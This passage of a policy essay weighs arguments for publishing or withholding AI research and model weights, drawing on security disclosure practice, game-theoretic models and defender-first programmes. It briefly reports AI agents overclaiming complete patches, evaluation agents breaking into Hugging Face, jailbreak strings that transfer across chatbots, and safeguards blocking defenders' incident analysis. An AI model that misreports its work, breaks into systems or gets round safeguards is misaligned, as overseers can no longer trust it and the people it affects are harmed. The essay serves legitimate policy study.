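Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, think AI researchers should learn more from computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, and security experts now distrust systems that depend on hiding how they work. Attackers can still find a hidden flaw, and publishing it brings in more people to fix it and teaches other designers what to avoid. Companies used to threaten researchers who reported flaws, and many now pay them. Hall and colleagues think AI companies are repeating the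 early mistakes, for instance with terms of service that forbid tests that researchers need to run.

Shevlane and Dafoe's example of anonymized data is a difficult case for them because the weakness was in what organizations habitually did, rather than in software. Organizations used to publish census data, film-viewing histories and student records with the names removed, believing that this protected people. Researchers then showed that they could identify individuals in such data. No patch could withdraw what was already public, but the demonstrations made organizations more careful about what they published, which earlier warnings had largely failed to do. Publication can therefore help change a social practice, though it probably helped here that only a limited number of organizations had to change, rather than the general public.

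Hall and colleagues are more cautious about misuse itself. They compare AI with encrypted messaging and Tor, software that lets people use the internet anonymously. Criminals use both, but so do journalists and dissidents, and security researchers have overwhelmingly defended work on such tools. Hall and colleagues concede that the parallels are "limited". They also mention AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison because its weaknesses, like AI's, are hard to fix. This is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's view.

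Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different kinds of disclosure. Hall and colleagues mostly defend openness about how AI systems work, so that outsiders can examine systems that already affect them, while Shevlane and Dafoe are concerned with research that gives readers a new capability. A court could reveal much about an algorithm that helps set bail, for example, without making voice fraud any easier.

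### Is software still the easy case?

Coordinated disclosure gives a software maker time, typically 90 days, to fix a flaw before it becomes public. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for this to work. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the maker must be able to patch it before attackers find it, and users must be able to install the patch before attackers work out the flaw from it. AI makes all three harder to meet. Anyone with a capable model can search for the same flaws, and the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Software companies take about 63 days on average to remedy a flaw, according to industry data used in the paper.

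Shevlane and Dafoe count attackers' ability to find flaws on their own as a reason to publish. Landolt and colleagues count it as a reason against coordinated disclosure, which keeps a flaw secret while the maker writes a patch. Both can be right, because when attackers already know a flaw, publishing it does little harm and keeping it secret doesn't help much. AI therefore weakens the case for waiting to disclose a flaw more than the case for disclosing it.

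Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that private reports of software flaws no longer deserve special treatment. He used to teach new colleagues that they should respond promptly to these reports because the person reporting was offering rare insight and keeping it confidential until a fix was ready. Now maintainers and attackers can both run models that he considers as good as almost any security researcher, so the insight is no longer rare and confidentiality protects much less. The hard part is working out which reported flaws are real. This is one maintainer's opinion, but the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, had just closed its reporting channels for a month, a decision Valsorda at first thought went too far.

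Defenders have gained from the same models. Microsoft fixed about 972 flaws in its September 2026 update, compared with a then-record 570 in July. On his blog, the security expert Bruce Schneier called this a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He expects the numbers to keep rising, then fall as the models run out of flaws to find. He also warns that users now have to install patches immediately.

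Some owners take years to fix a published flaw. Schneier's blog also describes a flaw in ballot scanners that lets someone recover the order in which people voted. Nearly four years after its disclosure, the flaw had not been completely fixed, and AI had made the original paper easier to use. A tester who gave the paper to a coding agent could still use the flaw to study voters in Georgia's May 2026 primary.

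Landolt and colleagues also built a game in which an AI company decides when attackers and defenders get its new model. Defenders must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Attackers must find the flaw and build a working attack, or derive one from the patch. Each round lasts a week, and each step succeeds with a probability *p* that depends on the model, so it takes 1/*p* weeks on average.

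With the probabilities for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a patch takes about 35 weeks (1/0.07 + 1/0.09 + 1/0.12, plus one week to ship) and an attack takes about 39 (1/0.07 + 1/0.04). With the probabilities for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first released only to selected organizations, a patch takes about 10 weeks and an attack about 7. This rough calculation leaves out attacks derived from patches, which the full game includes.

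In the full game, when both sides moved together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while defenders' losses fell only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22 in the game's units. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had only the previous model, attack frequency fell to 0.26 and losses to 9.47.

Landolt and colleagues attribute this to defenders having more steps to complete, but the attackers' lead in the rough calculation comes largely from the probabilities. Between the two models, the chance of building an attack rises more than sixfold, while the chance of writing a patch rises only about threefold. These chances are estimates from five simulated experts, all of them GPT-5.1 playing different roles. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates to reflect the experts' disagreements, early access for defenders was still the best policy in 80 to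 95 percent of trials. However, five copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) measured attack and repair directly by giving three AI agents the same 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory. An attack succeeded if it produced the flaw's observable effects, and a repair succeeded if the patched program could be built and no longer showed those effects.

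| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repairs minus attacks, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair than at attack, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. The gap also reflects weaker attacking more than better repair, since GPT-5.5 made 40 more successful attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs. Results varied with the software. Repair scored higher than attack in two of five test environments built around flaws with no public solution, and attack scored higher in the other three. Repair did better on a separate set of cryptographic tasks.

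Heldt and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a patch written by an AI agent removes a flaw completely. After a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 intervals (18 percent), where an interval is a period between tests in which the code did not change. Some intervals captured unfinished work, so this is not a failure rate for finished patches. The agents were also poor judges of their own work. They reported a complete repair in 12 cases with no public solution, and 9 of those repairs got less than full marks. A human maintainer would normally review a patch before shipping it, so these results are a better argument against trusting unreviewed AI patches than against patching in general.

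### A narrower gap

Software is a less reassuring example than it was in 2020, but people still find it hard to distrust a familiar voice. If disclosing software flaws now helps defenders less than it used to, AI and software differ less, and Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison is weaker. That would not affect their claim that publishing AI research often harms security. Refuting that claim would require evidence that defenders usually gain more from such research than attackers do, for example because cheap identity checks had sharply reduced voice fraud.

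A bigger change since 2020 is that people can now also misuse AI to find and exploit software flaws, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about fake voices and fake news. Software flaws are weaknesses in code, which by Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning are the easiest kind to repair. Research on models that can find these flaws may therefore help defenders more than research on voice cloning, provided that defenders have time to write patches and the patches work. A software maker with six months' early access to a hacking model can use that time to fix its code, while a bank with the same early access to a voice cloner would have to change how its staff and customers check who is calling.

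## How should researchers decide what to release?

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to work out and compare the security value of each form of disclosure open to them, from the basic idea to a tool that anyone can use. A team could publish its findings but share some tools only with other scientists. It could also put extra work into defensive tools and guidance, and publish those more freely than the rest of the research. By Shevlane and Dafoe's own reasoning, releasing a defensive tool more freely helps only if attackers gain little from it. Grover's fake-news detector was a poor candidate for freer release because it was nearly the same model as Grover's fake-news generator.

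In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a paper by the family of models and methods likely to follow from it. They consider "AI" too broad a category to judge at once, since a lie detector, a robotic soldier and a program that poses as a person on a dating app carry different risks. A single paper is too narrow, because its authors may overlook what others will build from it. For example, work on generating images later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, critics objected that nobody could steer its text well enough to automate a disinformation campaign, but within months Grover and CTRL had begun to remove that weakness.

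That advice needs a limit, and Shevlane and Dafoe do not give one. Almost any advance in AI eventually contributes to some harm, so a researcher who counted every such harm would publish nothing. It seems reasonable to give more weight to misuses that need only modest further work, as steering generated text did, than to those that would need another discovery.

Shevlane and Dafoe also want AI researchers to learn from more fields than computer security. The Manhattan Project was more secretive than influenza researchers, who are often more secretive than people who find software flaws. The norms AI researchers adopt should come from a legitimate process and still work when AI is much more capable. Zellers had felt the lack of such a process when his team made up its own rules for vetting applicants. Secrecy also makes oversight harder, because outsiders use publications to learn what laboratories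 are working on and to hold them to account for the safety and ethics of that work.

### If someone else will publish anyway

A researcher who worries about a result may reason that another group will soon publish it, or that it adds little to the existing literature. Shevlane and Dafoe's most contestable rule is that researchers should set both arguments aside and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

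An example with invented numbers shows why researchers might coordinate their decisions about what to release. Suppose five groups can each produce the same hazardous result. Each publication brings 5 units of benefit, and the first also does 100 units of harm, because attackers need only one copy. A group that expects the others to publish concludes that its own publication would add benefit and no further harm. If all five reason this way and publish, they do 100 units of harm for 25 of benefit, when they could have avoided the harm by all holding back.

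But the rule works only if others will follow it. If one of the five will publish regardless of what the others do, the other four prevent no harm by holding back, and they give up 20 units of benefit.

A group that doesn't know whether the others will publish has to estimate how likely they are to do so. If each of the other four has an even chance of publishing, the chance that all four hold back is 1 in 16. Publishing then adds about 6 units of expected harm (100/16), slightly more than its benefit of 5. If there were five other groups instead of four, the expected harm would fall to about 3, and publishing would be the better choice. The case for restraint therefore weakens quickly as more groups become able to produce the result.

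This example doesn't account for time. Holding back can be worthwhile even if somebody eventually publishes, as long as defenders use the delay. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 before any full-size model was public, so a good part of the field held back for some months.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) take nearly the opposite approach. They judge the release of a model's weights by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what closed models and older technology such as web search already allow. An assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk and defenses, and looks for evidence of what open models add. The assessor then considers how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

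When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They concluded that the six had not shown that open models increase the risk to society, not that the studies were wrong. They judged the marginal risk of open image models to be considerable, because people can adapt them to make sexual images of a particular person and nobody can recall the copies. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defense would not shift dramatically as models improved. The 2026 measurements of AI attack and repair make both assumptions much less safe.

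If developers assess marginal risk by comparing each release only with the last one, small increases can add up to a large one. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule avoids this weakness, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as the "boiling frog" problem. For example, if twenty releases each raise the risk by 5 percent, the final risk is about 2.7 times the original. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects such comparisons between successive open-weight releases as a "slippery slope", partly because nobody can withdraw open weights.

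*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that a company comparing itself with a rival can't easily measure the rival's model or safeguards, so it may wrongly conclude that weakening its own safeguards will add no risk.

One remedy is to measure against the risk at a fixed date. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes this as an option for developers alongside marginal risk. It stops the baseline from rising, but a developer may then withhold a model that gives attackers nothing they don't already have. Even a comparison that is accurate on release day can go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) keeps marginal risk as a test but notes that users can later weaken a model's safeguards by training it further.

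The right approach depends on who is deciding. A conference, funder or regulator sets rules for many groups at once, which can make it less likely that someone else will publish what one group withholds. Shevlane and Dafoe's question suits these bodies well. A single developer whose example nobody will follow has more reason to use marginal risk, though it should count any useful delay from withholding. It should also distinguish models that are already public from models it expects others to publish, because that expectation will come true if every developer acts on it.

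Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models...*, doubts that a common rule is possible in cybersecurity, because restriction would require a level of cooperation that the United States and China have not achieved on other issues. He also argues that open-weight models, whose safeguards attackers can remove, are only a few months behind closed ones. He therefore wants companies to offer their best closed models widely, with monitoring, and American laboratories to release stronger open models.

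Commey reports measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute that support Saxe's view of how fast capabilities spread. In July 2026 the leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. But even four months is about twice the 63 days that software companies take on average to fix a flaw, so a delay of that length can still be useful. Saxe's argument is also much weaker for a discovery that only one group is close to making.

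### From papers to model weights

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about research papers. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues apply the same framework to releasing the weights of large general-purpose models. They conclude that developers should not release the weights of some future models, at least at first.

The 2023 paper also credits Shevlane and Dafoe with the tentative conclusion that openness will probably favor offense more as AI models grow in capability and complexity. They made no such claim about a trend in their 2020 paper. They tentatively concluded only that publishing AI research harms security on balance "in a significant fraction of cases", and does so more often than publishing software flaws. They did expect more powerful technology to open up further harmful uses, but defenders might gain even more. Shevlane commented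 on a draft of the 2023 paper, so he may have had no objection to the stronger claim, but it still needs its own evidence.

Seger and colleagues also make their own arguments, and the better ones are specific to model weights. Anyone with a copy of a model can disable its safeguards or train it further for a harmful purpose, for far less than it cost to build. They estimate that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on training the largest Llama 2 model, while running it costs between 0.2 and 6 cents for a 750-word prompt. Published weights can also make other models easier to attack. Researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that make a chatbot obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

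Flaws in open models are also harder to fix than ordinary software flaws, even when the developer knows exactly what to change. People usually have good reason to install a software patch, because it protects them. But a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, so users who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

These are reasons to think that open weights become more dangerous as models become more capable, but they don't establish whether releasing weights helps attackers more than defenders. A more capable model may also be better at repairing code, and Seger and colleagues accept that the offense-defense balance will vary with the model, its use and the parts released.

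In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) moves away from the question of what information to publish and proposes that developers let people use a model through an online service, without giving them the means to copy or alter it. The developer can then set rules, monitor use and withdraw dangerous abilities. He illustrates the limits of partial publication with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Microsoft published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model fully, and others could not use it at all, so the omission did not separate good uses from bad ones.

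### What researchers and companies do now

Some evaluators now treat AI flaws differently according to whether anyone can fix them. Under its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the nonprofit Transluce generally warns developers before publishing a security vulnerability, and generally waits no more than 60 days if the system is public. A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is clearly undesirable, would meaningfully help malicious people cause near-term harm, and has a specific, feasible technical fix. These include ordinary software flaws and the most severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

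Transluce decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice of most other problems, such as flattery, manipulation or poor responses to users in distress. It considers whether the developer could and would fix the problem during the waiting period. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly warn against applying software disclosure deadlines to problems that have no patch.

Publishing a flaw can still be better than keeping it secret when no fix exists. If a chatbot flatters its users, for example, publicity may help people choose a better one and will hardly help a criminal. Transluce makes an exception for details that would mainly help attackers, such as how to make dangerous materials, and notes that this applies especially to open-weight models that nobody can patch.

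Researchers who build hacking agents are much less careful. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 papers that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems. In 31 of them, the authors acknowledged that others could misuse such work. Only 8 of the 54 reported a specific countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or advising defenders on how to resist AI attackers. Researchers released code or attack prompts for 27 of the papers, and only 4 of those 27 reported a specific countermeasure. Nine teams deliberately got around a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the company that ran the model.

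Happe and Cito could count only what authors wrote down, so the 8 would not include a team that withheld its code for safety reasons without saying so. Counting generic advice to defenders raises the number to 17. Even so, few authors followed Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to give a release a defensive bias.

Security conferences may be able to enforce something closer to a field-wide rule. Six leading ones had ethics requirements for 2026 and reserved the right to reject papers that ignored them. USENIX Security, for example, requires authors to list either their mitigations or the risks they left unmitigated. Happe and Cito expect that authors could meet most of these requirements by describing possible harm without reducing it. Authors can post preprints without meeting any conference's rules, and 19 of the 54 papers came from a supplementary search for preprints. Shevlane (2023), in *The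 artefacts of intelligence*, similarly concluded from 42 interviews with AI researchers that the existing scientific field gives new rules "an insecure footing".

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first. On 7 April 2026 it made the model available to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The company expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to act before that happened. For many unpatched flaws, it published only a cryptographic fingerprint of the details. After a flaw was fixed, it could then reveal the details and show that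 it had not changed them.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organizations. In October Anthropic moved to three tiers of access for which security professionals can apply. The number of flaws found is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of them users had patched before attackers could find them.

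### Whom does waiting delay?

Whether such a head start works depends on how fast each side moves. Landolt and colleagues found in their game that early access for defenders usually helped. Commey's model clarifies the conditions by expressing two of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors as rates: how fast each actor would find a substitute anyway, and how fast defenders turn access into protection.

In Commey's formula, release adds *q*·e^(−λ*t*) to an actor's expected capability, where *q* is how useful the model is to the actor, λ is the yearly rate at which the actor finds substitutes, and *t* is the number of years. The table compares the earlier example with two variations, all after one year.

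| Assumptions | Adversaries' gain | Defenders' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal usefulness (*q* = 1); adversaries' rate 0.2, defenders' rate 1.5 | 0.819 | 0.223 |
| Equal usefulness; rates swapped | 0.223 | 0.819 |
| Model five times as useful to adversaries; adversaries' rate 2, defenders' rate 0.5 | 0.677 | 0.607 |

If a model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, releasing it gives more help to whichever side would be slower to find a substitute. The last row shows that a large enough difference in usefulness can outweigh the difference in speed. Unskilled attackers gain almost the full value of the model from its release, because they would hardly ever find a substitute. The same release might therefore help an amateur a great deal and a foreign intelligence agency very little. Whether release does net harm still depends on how much harm must be prevented to offset a given amount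 of harm done.

Commey applies the same reasoning to a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders can use a model before the public can. The head start is real only if those defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

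μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λ = 4). A one-year window then succeeds only 11.0 percent of the time, and even an endless one would succeed only 11.1 percent of the time. With Commey's baseline rates (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), the formula gives a one-year window about a 70 percent chance of success.

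These inputs are all illustrative, because nobody has measured how long sophisticated adversaries take to find a substitute or how long different defenders take to turn access into working protection. The 11 percent is therefore not an estimate of Project Glasswing's chances. It shows that it is hard to judge a window's value from its length without also knowing how fast defenders patch and how fast attackers catch up.

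Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also block defenders in an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards but having a vetted model in reserve. As Commey notes, the incident doesn't show that releasing weights would have prevented the attack.

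Commercial interests complicate these decisions. Commey points out that a company earns subscription revenue from controlled access even if the restriction gives defenders no useful time. A company that publishes weights may also gain users and weaken its rivals while other people are harmed by misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe's concern for outside scrutiny therefore applies to restricted models as much as to published ones. Outsiders would need to know who received early access, when those recipients deployed their fixes and when attackers obtained something comparable. Without such records, Commey argues, nobody can tell a defensive head start from "privileged access that never became protection".
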